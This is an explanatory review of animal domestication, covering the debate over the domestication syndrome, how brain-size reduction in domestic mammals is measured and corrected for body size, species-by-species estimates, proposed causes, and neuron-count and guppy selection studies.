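In the wild, males of many species fight for mates, which favours large bodies, horns and big canine teeth. Herders separate fighting males and get rid of dangerous ones, so these features lose much of their value. Once people control breeding, females have fewer males to choose from, which weakens selection for bright colours, calls and other displays. Steady food and fewer predators remove much of the advantage of breeding in one short season. Captivity is stressful, and stressed mothers have fewer and weaker young, so females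 that stay calm near people leave more descendants.

This would explain why domestic species change in different ways. For example, horns should shrink in species whose males fight with them, while calls should change in species whose males compete by calling. Neural crest cells help to form horns, teeth, pigment and the glands that regulate stress. Gleeson and Wilson think selection on reproduction would often affect these tissues, and that it is therefore a coincidence that so many domestication traits involve neural crest cells.

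Their best example is a colony of wild brown rats that Helen King and Henry Donaldson began breeding in captivity in the early twentieth century. Only six of the 20 wild females bred, and they destroyed or neglected most of their young, so the researchers gave some litters to tame albino foster mothers. Over 25 generations the rats became more fertile than wild ones and lost their fear of people, though King wrote that she had made no attempt to tame them. Piebald, hooded and albino coats also appeared, along with a short-tailed form.

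The colony shows that deliberate selection for tameness is not necessary, but it doesn't separate the effects of reproductive disruption from those of tameness. If frightened mothers lost their litters, captivity itself was selecting for calm animals. Inbreeding might also explain the unusual coats. With so few founders, relatives soon have to mate, and their young can inherit two copies of a rare variant whose effects were hidden in the wild population.

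Gleeson and Wilson also point to island animals, which often become less fearful without contact with people. The extinct Falkland Islands wolf looked domesticated enough that some researchers once suspected prehistoric people had influenced it. If new conditions on an island can produce the same traits, animals can develop them without captivity or deliberate breeding.

The weakness of this hypothesis is that its four pathways act differently on each sex and species, so it can fit almost any result unless researchers state in advance which pathway should affect which trait. It also doesn't specifically explain white patches, one of the most widespread traits. Gleeson and Wilson accept that piebald coats may come from mild neural crest defects, so they dispute only how much the neural crest explains. White patches could also spread because predators no longer pick out conspicuous animals.

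### Separate causes in each species

The changes seen in domestic animals may have no common cause. Johnsson and colleagues recommend studying particular traits in particular species, which has already produced clear results about individual species, though not about domestic animals in general. Dogs, for example, adapted to starchy food through changes in the enzyme that digests it, and domestic goats acquired genes for resistance to gut parasites by interbreeding with another population.

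Tameness seems to have several genetic causes, since the leading candidate genes in rats do not match those in foxes. But sheep and goats show signs of selection in some of the same parts of their genomes, perhaps because they are close relatives that people kept in similar ways.

### Whether there is a syndrome at all

Sánchez-Villagra and colleagues distinguish whether domestication traits really occur together from whether the neural crest causes them. Much of the dispute over the syndrome's existence comes from critics and defenders combining these two questions in different ways.

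In their 2019 critique, Lord and colleagues defined the syndrome as traits that become more common as a direct result of selection for tameness, through pleiotropy or linkage. Wright, Henriksen and Johnsson objected in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* that this definition assumes the explanation it is meant to test. It excludes evidence from any population not selected for tameness, including King's rats. They prefer to establish which traits domestic animals share first and then look for the cause. Lord and colleagues replied that Wright's group had reached a different conclusion only by relaxing the definition, and that the data still did not show that a syndrome exists.

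The answer can depend on the definition. Suppose that white patches became common in domestic herds only because predators no longer picked out pale animals. The patches would be part of the syndrome if it were defined as the traits that domestic animals share, or as the traits that domestication caused. They would not count under the 2019 definition, because selection for tameness did not produce them.

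The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither thinks anyone has shown a single genetic mechanism behind the traits, and both exclude features that breeders later added on purpose. Johnsson and Wright also helped write the most detailed critique of the neural crest hypothesis, although they believe in a syndrome with a small core of traits.

Johnsson and colleagues treat brain size as a core trait, while Lord and colleagues doubt the evidence for most species. Here they disagree about facts as well as definitions. Better measurements of brains and bodies could resolve this, but changing the definition cannot.

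## How brain loss is measured and how large it is

Researchers measure brain loss by comparing a domestic animal's brain with the brain a wild relative of the same body size would have. Weighing a wild brain and a domestic one isn't enough, because bigger animals normally have bigger brains and domestic animals often differ in size from their wild relatives. The claim that pigs have lost a third of their brain means that a pig's brain is a third smaller than the brain a wild boar of the same size would have.

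Many of the commonly cited percentages for brain loss come from a 1988 summary by the German zoologist Dieter Kruska. In *The mammalian brain under domestication*, Balcarcel, Geiger and colleagues (2022) went back to the studies behind it, most of which date from 1920 to 1980. They reviewed 62 works, 34 of which tested for a change in total brain size.

### Brain mass and endocranial volume

The most direct method is to remove the brain and weigh it, usually fresh. Museums hold far more skulls than brains, so many studies use endocranial volume, the volume of the space inside the skull. Traditionally, researchers fill the braincase with small beads or pellets and measure how much it holds. CT scans now give the same volume, and *Endocasts and brain volume of dogs* (2023) uses them to estimate brain size in 159 breeds. Researchers can also calculate the volume from the length, width and height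 of the braincase, with about 97–98% accuracy.

The space inside a skull also holds membranes, fluid and blood vessels, and how closely its volume matches brain size varies between species. A 20% smaller braincase therefore does not prove that the brain is exactly 20% smaller.

### Correcting for body size

Researchers usually assume that brain size and body size follow a straight line once both are converted to logarithms:

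log(brain) = *a* + *b* × log(body).

The intercept *a* sets the height of the line, and the slope *b* determines how fast brain size rises with body size. If *b* were 1, an animal twice as heavy would have a brain twice as large. Actual slopes are below 1, so larger animals tend to have smaller brains relative to their weight.

Suppose farmers breed an animal until it weighs twice as much as its wild ancestor, while its brain stays the same size. The animal has lost no brain tissue, but its brain is now smaller than expected for its body. With a slope of 0.25, the brain should be 1.19 times as large (2^0.25), so it is about 16% too small (1/1.19 = 0.84). With a slope of 0.75, it should be 1.68 times as large, so it is about 41% too small.

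Slopes are typically near 0.75 in comparisons across many mammal species and near 0.25 in comparisons between adults of one species. The lower slope usually suits domestic animals better because they are the same species as the wild animals they are compared with, or a very close relative.

Most of the studies in the review fitted one line to the wild animals and another to the domestic ones, then tested whether the slopes differed, rather than choosing a slope in advance. If the lines are parallel, the gap between them gives the reduction. In Kruska's 1970 study of pigs, the domestic line was 0.178 below the wild one in base-10 logarithms, a reduction of 33.6%, since 10^−0.178 = 0.664. If the lines aren't parallel, the gap depends on body size and no single percentage describes it. Manfred Röhrs and Peter Ebinger found this in 1978 when they compared the endocranial volumes of dogs and wolves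 relative to skull length, so they had no single percentage to report for volume.

The slope could make a large difference to estimates of brain loss in rabbits. Brusini and colleagues used MRI to compare rabbits' brain sizes with the sizes expected for their bodies. The ratio of actual to expected size, called the encephalization quotient, was 0.22 in domestic rabbits and 0.46 in wild ones. Domestic rabbits therefore seem to have lost more than half of their relative brain size, but a 1973 study found a reduction of only 13%.

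The domestic rabbits weighed nearly four times as much as the wild ones in both studies. Encephalization quotients often use a slope of about two-thirds, which predicts that a rabbit four times as heavy will have a brain 2.5 times as large. If Brusini and colleagues used that slope, the domestic rabbits' brains were about 1.2 times as large as the wild rabbits'. At a slope of 0.25, those brains would be only 15% smaller than expected for their body weight, close to the 1973 result.

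### Choosing a measure of body size

Body weight is a poor guide to a fat animal's size, so many researchers use net weight, which leaves out some combination of organs, fur and fat. Kruska subtracted the intestines from the weight of his wild boar but took 45% off that of his domestic pigs, 10% for organs and 35% for fat. At a slope of 0.25, taking 45% off a pig's weight lowers its expected brain size by 14%, so the brain loss appears smaller. A larger study in 2017 found a reduction of 41%, but it is unclear whether it deducted anything for organs or fat.

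Thin wild animals cause the same kind of error. The wild Mongolian gerbils in one study weighed 11–22% less than those in other studies, possibly because they were short of food. At a slope of 0.25, their low weight would make their brains look about 3–6% too large for their bodies and exaggerate the brain loss in domestic gerbils.

Using skull length to correct for body size avoids the problem of fat, but many domestic animals have shorter snouts. A short snout makes an animal seem smaller than it is, so its brain seems larger for its size. In guinea pigs, the usual measure of skull length is about 5% shorter than in wild cavies after correction for size. In one study, guinea pigs' endocranial volume was 12% smaller than that of wild cavies when corrected by skull length and 16% smaller when corrected by body weight. Balcarcel and colleagues write that the short skulls probably led to an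 overestimate of the loss, but short skulls should have made the loss look smaller.

The choice made an even larger difference in laboratory rats, where endocranial volume was 6% smaller relative to skull length and 17% smaller relative to body weight. For pigs, Röhrs and Ebinger found an 18.5% reduction in endocranial volume relative to skull length. Balcarcel and colleagues found a 24.7% reduction relative to the width of the foramen magnum, the opening through which the spinal cord leaves the skull. All the methods showed a loss in pigs, but the largest estimate was more than twice the smallest.

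### Choosing the wild animal

Comparing a domestic animal with the wrong wild species can distort estimates of brain loss, as happened with South American camelids. An older study pooled llamas and alpacas, compared them with guanacos and found a reduction of 17.6%. Genetic work has since shown that alpacas descend mainly from vicuñas. In 2021, Balcarcel's group reanalysed the brain weights, comparing llamas with guanacos and alpacas with vicuñas, and found a reduction of 15.4% in llamas but only 6.8% in alpacas. New skull measurements in the 2022 review gave nearly the same figure for llamas, but showed that alpacas had an endocranial volume 16.5% larger than vicuñas. Alpacas have interbred heavily with llamas, so we can't learn much about domestication from either alpaca figure.

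Studies of sheep used the European mouflon as the wild animal, but mouflons may descend from early domestic sheep that went wild. If those early sheep already had smaller brains, comparing domestic sheep with mouflons would miss part of the loss. Domestic horses have no living wild ancestor, so researchers use Przewalski's horse, whose lineage split from that of domestic horses 38,000 to 72,000 years ago. Most living Przewalski's horses come from captive stock, and captivity itself can alter a skull.

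Older studies compared domestic cats with several kinds of wildcat, including European ones, although domestic cats descend mainly from the African wildcat. Lesch and colleagues (2022), in *Cranial volume and palate length of cats*, repeated the measurements with both African and European wildcats. Domestic cats had smaller braincases than either species, and hybrids between domestic cats and European wildcats fell in between. The earlier finding of a smaller brain therefore held, but the apparent shortening of the face did not, because domestic cats' palates were shorter than those of European wildcats but longer than those of African ones.

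### Reductions by species

The mammal figures below come from the review by Balcarcel and colleagues, and the last column lists the original studies. Body weight is net where marked.

| Animal | Reduction | Brain measure and size correction | Original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 34% | Brain mass, net body weight | Kruska, 1970 |
| Ferret | 29% | Brain mass, body weight; young animals included | Espenkötter, 1982 |
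| Dog | 29% | Brain mass, body weight | Röhrs and Ebinger, 1978 |
| Cattle | 26% | Endocranial volume, muzzle width | Balcarcel's group, 2021 |
| Sheep | 24% | Brain mass, body weight | Ebinger, 1974 |
| Cat | 24% | Brain mass, body weight | Röhrs and Ebinger, 1978 |
| Cat | 18% | Endocranial volume, skull length | Röhrs and Ebinger, 1978 |
| Mongolian gerbil | 18% | Brain mass, net body weight | Stuermer and others, 2003 |
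| Horse | 16% | Brain mass, body weight | Röhrs and Ebinger, 1998 |
| Goat | 16% | Endocranial volume, foramen magnum | Balcarcel and colleagues |
| Llama | 15% | Brain mass, net body weight | Balcarcel's group, 2021 |
| Guinea pig | 14% | Brain mass, net body weight | Kruska, 2014 |
| Rabbit | 13% | Brain mass, body weight | Fischer, 1973 |
| Laboratory rat | 9% | Brain mass, body weight | Ebinger, 1972 |
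| American mink | 19% | Brain mass, net body weight | Kruska, 1996 |
| American mink | None | Endocranial volume, skull length | Tamlin and others, 2009 |
| Laboratory mouse | None | Brain mass, net body weight | Frick and Nord, 1963 |
| Turkey | 35% | Brain mass, body weight | Ebinger and Röhrs, 1995 |
| Pigeon | 7% | Brain mass, body weight | Ebinger and Löhmer, 1984 |

The exact order of the animals in the table means little because the methods differ so much. For instance, the cattle figure is an average over 71 breeds, and the loss varied between types of breed. The table omits the often-quoted 20–30% for camels because it comes from a study that combined camels with horses and gave no separate figure for either.

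The evidence that most domestic mammals have smaller brains is much better than the evidence for any particular percentage. Correcting for body weight can make fat domestic animals' brains seem reduced when they aren't, but this can't explain the results in pigs, sheep, cats and horses, whose braincases are also smaller relative to skull length. Short snouts would normally hide this loss by shortening the skull. In their 2019 critique, Lord and colleagues accepted that there was good evidence of a relative reduction only in pigs. Later work on goats, cattle and cats makes that position harder to defend, although many of the older results come from the same few German researchers and share their methods.

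Crosses between wolves and poodles suggest that the difference in brain weight is largely inherited. *The Australian dingo* describes a study of 45 wolves, 22 dogs and 82 hybrids, in which wolf brains were 29.8% heavier than poodle brains, making poodle brains 23% lighter than wolf brains. First-generation hybrids had brains about 16% lighter than wolves. When hybrids bred with each other, about 30% of their young had brain weights like those of the original wolves or poodles.

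If a single gene caused the whole difference, 50% of these second-generation hybrids should match one parent type or the other. If two genes of equal effect caused it, 12.5% should. The observed 30% might mean that a few genes have large effects, but brain weight varies within wolves and within poodles, so some hybrids would match a parent type even if many genes were involved.

Dogs' smaller brains also don't prove that domestication had an unusual effect. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, compared dogs' relative brain size with that of other members of the dog family, allowing for how closely the species are related, and found that the dog did not clearly stand out. Cosmos' *Has a cushy home life shrunk the brains of pet dogs* reports that the gap between dogs and wolves is more than 24%, which is within the range expected for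 wild canids. Domestication may well have shrunk dogs' brains, but evolution in the wild seems able to produce similarly large differences.

### Which parts shrink most

If every region of a brain shrinks by the same proportion, the brain's composition stays the same. Suppose a domestic animal's brain is 30% smaller than expected, and the amygdala, a region involved in fear, has a share of the brain that is a tenth smaller than before domestication. The amygdala is then 37% smaller than expected, since 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Only the drop in its share shows that domestication shrank the amygdala proportionally more than the rest of the brain.

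Balcarcel and colleagues, citing Kruska, report that in most species the amygdala shrinks more than any other part of the brain. *The Australian dingo* instead reports that the regions for higher processing are the most affected. The domestic rabbits' relatively small amygdala fits the first account, but the tame foxes' partly enlarged amygdala does not.

Later breeding can also change the brain in ways that early domestication did not. *Brain–Behavior Differences in Premodern and Modern Lineages of Domestic Dogs* compares MRI scans of 72 dogs from modern breeds with scans of 13 dogs from older lineages. The modern breeds had a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in perception and learning, and a smaller amygdala. Cortex measurements predicted how trainable individual dogs were, and amygdala measurements predicted their fear scores. Because the study compared only dogs,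 its results concern recent breeding rather than the change from wolf to dog. With only 13 dogs from older lineages, a few unusual populations could have influenced the comparison.

### Prehistoric dogs

Comparisons of living animals can't show when dogs' brains became smaller. Cucchi, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established*, therefore compared the braincase volumes of modern and prehistoric dogs and wolves. The modern skulls came from as far away as Australia, and the prehistoric ones were about 35,000 to 5,000 years old. According to ScienceAlert, the prehistoric skulls came from Belgium and France, and the researchers used CT scans and compared each braincase's volume with the length of the skull.

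Accounts of the study differ on the number of skulls. The abstract gives 185 modern and 22 prehistoric skulls, a total of 207. ScienceAlert and Qubit's *A kutyák agya az elmúlt ötezer évben elkezdett zsugorodni* (2026) give 163 modern and 22 prehistoric, a total of 185, so the abstract may have given the total as the number of modern skulls.

Two of the prehistoric skulls belonged to "protodogs", animals that some researchers consider very early dogs. One, from Goyet in Belgium, was about 35,000 years old, and the other, from France, was about 15,000 years old. Neither had a smaller brain than wolves of its time, and the Goyet animal's was slightly larger for its size. Dogs from the Late Neolithic, about 5,000 years ago, had brains 46% smaller than those of wolves from the same period. Qubit reports an average reduction of 32% for modern dogs, including dingoes and free-living dogs without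 pedigrees. The Star's *Dogs' brains shrank by half in course of domestication, study shows* (2026) therefore gives a figure that applies to the Neolithic dogs, not to dogs in general.

The 46% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it remains after correction for body size. The Neolithic dogs had endocranial volumes like those of small terriers and toy breeds. If such a dog weighed 5 kg and a wolf 40 kg, a slope of 0.25 would predict that the dog's brain was 41% smaller from body size alone. An uncorrected 46% difference in volume would then leave a relative reduction of only about 9%. ScienceAlert describes the Neolithic dogs' brains as small relative to their skulls as well, which would make the loss much more than an effect of body size. But correction by skull length is the method Röhrs and Ebinger found unsuitable for dogs and wolves.

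The protodogs may not have been dogs. *3D morphometric analysis of fossil canid skulls contradicts the suggested domestication* compares the Goyet skull and other ancient canids with 315 modern wolves and 91 dogs of wolf-like breeds, and disputes the case for dogs in the Palaeolithic. A large brain would be unsurprising if the Goyet animal was a wolf, and wouldn't be evidence about early domestication. But if it was a dog, people and dogs lived together for many thousands of years before dogs' brains shrank.

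The title of Qubit's article says that dogs' brains began to shrink in the last 5,000 years, but the study shows only that they had shrunk by 5,000 years ago. The change could have happened at any time in the 10,000 years between the younger protodog and the Neolithic dogs. Allowen Evin, who co-led a separate study of ancient skulls, told the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (2025) that dogs' skulls were already shrinking between 9,700 and 8,700 years ago. Cucchi and colleagues, whose 22 prehistoric skulls include wolves and span 30,000 years, say that more Mesolithic and Neolithic dogs are needed to date the change in dogs' brains.

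Cucchi and colleagues also suggest, though they call it speculation, that the small-brained Neolithic dogs may have been warier. In their view, a brain that shrank so much might have kept proportionally less cortex and more of the deeper regions involved in emotion. The dogs would then have been anxious and perhaps hard to train, but useful for warning a settlement of threats.

If so, dogs with smaller brains would have been warier, the opposite of what people usually expect from domestication. This doesn't conflict with the evidence on tameness, because a dog can be tame with its owners and still bark at every stranger. But braincase volume doesn't show how much of the brain was cortex, and researchers can't test how Neolithic dogs behaved. They could still check whether living dogs with smaller brains for their body size are more fearful.

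## Why domesticated animals have smaller brains

Biologists have proposed five main reasons why domestic animals have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives. More than one could apply to the same species, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Captivity stunts the brain as each animal grows | Wild animals raised in captivity should have small brains too |
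| People bred larger bodies, and brains did not keep up | Relative brain size should fall only where bodies grew |
| Finding food and escaping predators no longer require a large brain | The brain regions that do this work should shrink most, and brain size should vary more |
| Animals that spend less energy on their brains grow faster or have more young | Small brains should go with large litters, fast growth or high milk yield |
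| People bred from calm animals, which had smaller brains | Selection for tameness alone should shrink the brain |

### Captivity during an animal's lifetime

*The endangered brain* reports that captive guppies and steelhead trout have smaller brains than wild ones. Among mammals, however, stripe-faced dunnarts (small Australian marsupials) showed no reduction after two to seven generations in captivity, although their keepers seem to have given them an unusually stimulating environment. Wild boar raised in captivity had slightly larger brains than free-living ones.

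*The Australian dingo* cites a comparison of 3,813 primates in which wild and captive animals had similar endocranial volumes but different body weights. Captivity can therefore change an animal's relative brain size just by changing its weight. But at least 89% of the primates were wild-caught, so the captive sample was much smaller.

The crosses between wolves and poodles are better evidence that genes influence brain size, because some second-generation hybrids again had brain weights like those of the original wolves or poodles. This is expected when hybrids pass on different combinations of genes, but upbringing would not produce it if all the hybrids lived in similar conditions.

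The brains of first-generation wolf-poodle hybrids were about 16% lighter than wolves' brains, which is closer to the poodle than to the wolf. If the genes' effects simply added up, the difference should have been about 11.5%, halfway between the two parents. Some of the variants that reduce brain weight may be partly dominant, or the hybrids may have had small bodies.

The crosses don't show why poodles inherited smaller brains, because the other four explanations all involve inherited changes. It would help to test each hybrid's behaviour as well as weigh its brain. If the same genetic variants made dogs calm and shrank their brains, the second-generation hybrids with the smallest brains should tend to be the tamest.

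### Bodies that outgrow brains

Chickens are the best example of an animal whose body outgrew its brain. *The domesticated brain* points out that almost all studies of brain loss confuse the effect of a smaller brain with that of a larger body, and many domestic animals have grown much larger. To separate these effects, the researchers crossed domestic chickens with red junglefowl and traced the inheritance of brain weight and body weight separately in the descendants.

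Brain weight and body weight mostly mapped to different places in the genome, so breeders could make the body much heavier without enlarging the brain in proportion. Domestic chickens have smaller brains than junglefowl relative to their body size, but their brains are slightly heavier in absolute terms, mainly because their cerebellum is larger.

This explanation works less well for mammals. *The Australian dingo* notes that most domesticated mammals have smaller bodies than their wild relatives. If brains are slow to follow changes in body size, an animal whose body shrank should have a large brain for its size. Dogs are generally smaller than wolves, and cattle are smaller than aurochs, their extinct wild ancestor, but both have small brains for their size. Body growth could still explain part of the loss in relative brain size in domestic rabbits, which are much heavier than wild ones.

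### Less need for a large brain

The most common explanation is relaxed selection. As Garamszegi and Kolm describe it, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and domestic animals need less of it to find food and mates or to avoid predators.

This assumes that a large brain helps animals in the wild. Some evidence comes from red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, where deer with larger braincases lived longer and had more young over their lifetimes. But a well-fed calf might grow both a larger brain and a healthier body, so the larger brain may not be why these deer did better.

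Relaxed selection should also make brain size more variable, because animals with unusually small brains survive. Endocranial volume does vary more among domestic mink than among wild mink. The researchers attributed this to a lack of direct selection on the brain, although mixing different farm strains could also increase variation.

Comparing laboratory rats with wild-type rats helps show which parts of the brain shrink with domestication. *Volumes of brain structures in captive wild-type and laboratory rats* reports MRI measurements of 50 brain regions in rats that all lived in captivity. Albino Wistar rats, a common laboratory strain, had smaller brains for their body weight than wild-type rats. Heavier rats would have a lower brain-to-body ratio anyway, so the differences between regions are more useful. The cortex, including areas that process sight and sound or control movement, was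 relatively smaller in the laboratory rats.

The smaller cortical areas fit relaxed selection, since laboratory rats have little use for sharp senses. But nearly all the areas were smaller in Wistar rats, while only a few were smaller in Brown Norway rats, a pigmented laboratory strain. Both strains live in laboratories, so a protected life cannot fully explain the difference. Wistar rats are albino, and albinism impairs vision, which might explain some of their losses.

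Some domestic birds have larger brain regions than wild strains. *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* gives homing pigeons as an example. People breed these birds to find their way home over long distances, so selection on some abilities may have become stronger.

*Endocasts and brain volume of dogs* reports no similar link between the work a dog was bred for and its relative brain size. It also reports that breeds more distantly related to wolves have relatively larger brains than closer relatives do. If relaxed selection had kept shrinking dogs' brains, the more distant breeds would more likely have smaller ones.

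Garamszegi and Kolm suggest that dogs may have needed to keep more of their mental abilities than livestock because they cooperate with people while remaining partly independent. But dogs' brains seem to have shrunk at least as much as those of sheep and cattle, which offers little support for this idea.

### Energy for growth and young

A smaller brain could also be an advantage. Garamszegi told European Scientist (*Dogs brains are getting bigger*) that the energy saved could go towards other purposes, such as producing more offspring. Relaxed selection alone only stops small-brained animals from dying out. If they also have more young, brains should shrink faster.

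*The Australian dingo* cites studies in which larger brains went with better survival but fewer offspring, as this explanation requires. However, *Endocasts and brain volume of dogs* reports no link between relative brain size and litter size among dog breeds.

That result is better evidence about modern breeds than about early dogs. A well-fed pet may have enough energy for both a large brain and a large litter, so one need not limit the other. Early dogs that lived on scraps would have had less energy to spare. Breeders also decide which dogs mate and how often, so a breed's litter size may be weak evidence of natural limits on reproduction.

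### Selection against fear and aggression

Domesticated animals' brains might instead have shrunk as a side effect of people choosing calm animals. If fear and aggression depend on certain brain regions being large, such as the amygdala, which is relatively small in domestic rabbits, then selecting against those traits could shrink those regions and the brain as a whole. Some of the best evidence for this comes from cattle, and some of the best evidence against it comes from the Siberian foxes.

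In *Intensive human contact correlates with smaller brains* (2021), Balcarcel's group compared 317 domestic cattle from 71 breeds with 13 aurochs. The cattle ranged from dairy cows, which people handle constantly, to the barely managed Chillingham herd in Britain. They also included bullfighting cattle, which breeders select for aggression.

The cattle breeds with the closest human contact had the smallest brains. Dairy cattle's brains were on average 30.6% smaller than those of aurochs, according to Balcarcel in The Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021). This was twice the reduction in bullfighting cattle, which had the largest brains of any domestic type.

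These cattle differ in more than docility. Dairy cows put far more energy into milk, so the energy explanation also predicts that they would have small brains. Their sheltered lives may have relaxed selection further, and differences in upbringing may matter too. The comparison alone can't separate these causes.

The measurement method could also affect the ranking. The researchers estimated endocranial volume from the outside of the skull and used muzzle width to correct for body size. A breed with an unusually broad muzzle would therefore seem to have a smaller brain for its size than it really has.

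Bullfighting cattle had brains about 15% smaller than those of aurochs, despite selection for aggression. Their ancestors' brains may have shrunk by that much before people began breeding cattle for bullfighting. If so, the later selection did not restore the brain to its original size.

The fox experiment separates the effects of selection on behaviour from most other effects of farm life. In *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness*, the neuroscientist Erin Hecht and her colleagues compared MRI scans of 30 male foxes from the tame population, the aggressive population and the conventional farm population, which served as the unselected control.

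Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, than the conventional foxes, and Harvard Gazette (2021) reports that their brains were also larger overall. Many of the same regions were larger in both lines, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and parts of the cortex involved in movement and touch.

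The result contradicts the claim that selecting for tameness necessarily shrinks the brain. It also doesn't show that tameness enlarges the brain, because the brains of foxes bred for aggression changed in the same direction. Hecht and colleagues suggest that rapid evolution of behaviour may at first increase grey matter. But both comparisons used the same conventional foxes, so both selected lines would look enlarged if those foxes happened to have unusually small brains.

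None of the scanned foxes came from the wild. Kistner and colleagues found larger braincases in wild foxes, which suggests that fur farming had already shrunk foxes' brains before Belyaev began selecting for tameness. If fur farmers had unintentionally favoured calm foxes, selection against fear could still explain the smaller brains.

By contrast, Gjøen, Cunha and Jensen (2023) found that selecting junglefowl for low fear of humans changed their brains in the same direction as chicken domestication, which has produced a smaller brain relative to body weight and a relatively larger cerebellum. Their paper, *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size*, covers 31 birds from lines that Jensen's group had selected for high or low fear over ten generations.

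In chicks, however, Katajamaa and Jensen found no significant difference in brain size after adjusting for body weight. Selecting for tameness may have enlarged the birds' bodies more than their brains, which would explain the low brain-to-body ratio without any loss of brain tissue.

In another version of the fear and aggression hypothesis, people may have bred from less aggressive males, which weakened male traits and shrank the brain. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* tests this idea using 92 adult skulls of wild, captive, feral and domestic pigs. Domestic pigs had brains 18% smaller than those of wild boar, but brain volume did not differ significantly between the sexes.

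The researchers say this refutes the hypothesis. It is evidence against a change limited to males, but a calm boar passes most of the same genes to his daughters as to his sons, so selection on males could shrink the brains of both sexes equally.

If the protodog from France really was a dog, the timing also fits this explanation poorly, because selection for calmness should have started before dogs' brains shrank.

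### Whether the dog's brain is exceptionally small

Garamszegi and Kolm collected brain and body sizes for 25 species of canids, the dog family, to test whether the dog's brain is unusual in size for its body weight. They fitted a line that predicts brain volume from body weight, leaving out the dog so that it could not influence the prediction. The dog would count as exceptional if its actual brain volume fell outside the range that contained 95% of the predictions.

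To approximate early dogs, the researchers used 11 breeds that originated more than 500 years ago, including the basenji, saluki and Siberian husky. On average, the breeds' brains were about 21% smaller than a simple line through all the canids would predict. Seven other canid species were further above or below the line.

Eight of the 11 breeds had brain volumes within the expected range. The akita, Alaskan malamute and chow chow counted as exceptions, with brains smaller than almost all the predictions. Only 1.1%, 4.0% and 2.6% of the predictions, respectively, were below their actual brain volumes. But a 95% range normally leaves out 2.5% at each end, and by that standard only the akita would be an exception.

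Some wild canids are as far from the line as dogs are, so a small brain alone can't identify an animal as domesticated. However, the study does not rule out an effect of domestication on dogs. Their brains could have shrunk through domestication and stayed within the normal range for canids, just as a person can lose weight through illness and still weigh as much as many healthy people.

Garamszegi told Cosmos that domestication should matter less to dogs' brain size than people had thought, because the study found no clear reduction compared with wolves. But according to the paper, the study was not designed to compare dogs with their wolf ancestor. His earlier work on breeds, in *Endocasts and brain volume of dogs*, found that dogs consistently had relatively smaller brains than wolves.

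The only clear exception among the wild canids was the common raccoon dog, whose brain was about 44% smaller than expected. It is also the only canid that hibernates. Garamszegi and Kolm suggest that long periods without food may prevent a hibernating species from evolving a large brain, because the brain constantly needs energy. Most domestic animals have a steadier food supply, so energy shortage is a less likely explanation for their small brains. Saving energy would matter to them mainly if it allowed them to grow faster or have more young.

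## What domestication does to problem solving and independence

If a domestic animal saves energy by having a smaller brain, it may also lose abilities that its wild relatives have. Brain size is only a rough guide to ability, because brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. Behavioural tests are more direct, but an animal can fail one because it is frightened, isn't hungry, or is waiting for someone to help.

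### Neurons in dogs and other carnivores

In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017), Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues counted neurons in eight species from the order that includes cats, dogs and bears. They dissolved brain tissue to release the cell nuclei, counted the nuclei under a microscope and used a label to identify which came from neurons. They focused mainly on the cerebral cortex because they think the number of neurons there is one of the main things that determine a species' mental abilities.

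| Animal | Weight of cortex | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 3 g | 39 million |
| Banded mongoose | 9 g | 116 million |
| Cat | 24 g | 250 million |
| Raccoon | 24 g | 438 million |
| Dog | 65 g | 528 million |
| Striped hyena | 67 g | 495 million |
| Lion | 140 g | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 222 g | 251 million |

The brown bear has about as many cortical neurons as the cat, although the bear's cortex weighs nine times as much. The figure for dogs is the average of two animals, a golden retriever with 627 million cortical neurons and a smaller mixed-breed dog with 429 million.

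Cats and dogs fitted the same general relationships between body weight, brain weight and neuron number as the wild species, so Jardim-Messeder and colleagues concluded that domestication has not changed the neuronal make-up of carnivores' brains. But they examined only one or two animals per species, and no wolves or wildcats. By their figures, the dogs' brains were also about 38% heavier than the general relationship predicts from body weight, and the ferrets' about 39% lighter. With that much scatter, the study could easily have missed the 29% reduction in brain size usually given for dogs. Counting neurons in wolves would be a better test.

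*Comparative cytoarchitectural and proteomic analysis of the primary motor cortex* (2026) reports that domestic pigs have fewer neurons of one type than wild boar in the part of the cortex that controls movement. The researchers suggest that wild boar may control their movements more finely, but they call for studies with more animals and for tests of behaviour.

### Guppies bred for large and small brains

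Species differ in much besides brain size, so comparing them can't show what a larger brain does. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers bred guppies, small freshwater fish, to change brain size within one species. They started with three separate populations of 75 pairs. Weighing a brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first. In each population, they then founded one line with the young of the 20% of pairs that had the largest brains for their body length, and another with the young of the 20% that had the smallest. This produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines, so chance is a less likely explanation for the results than in the single line of tame foxes.

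Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) found in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* that, after five generations of selection, large-brained females had brains about 15% heavier than those of small-brained females, with 12% more neurons.

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) reported both drawbacks and benefits of these larger brains. In the learning test, they placed a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and put food beside only one of the numbers. They later showed the cards without food and noted which way each fish swam first. Large-brained females more often swam toward the number that had been paired with food.

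The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that the small-brained fish might have been less hungry, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred one number of symbols. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that every fish ate during training, its only chance to feed. They had also found no significant difference in preference between the lines in untrained fish (*p* = 0.192), whereas the trained fish differed clearly (*p* = 0.006). The first point is a good answer to the claim that some fish never sampled the food. The second is weaker, because a significant result in one group and not in another does not show that the two groups differ.

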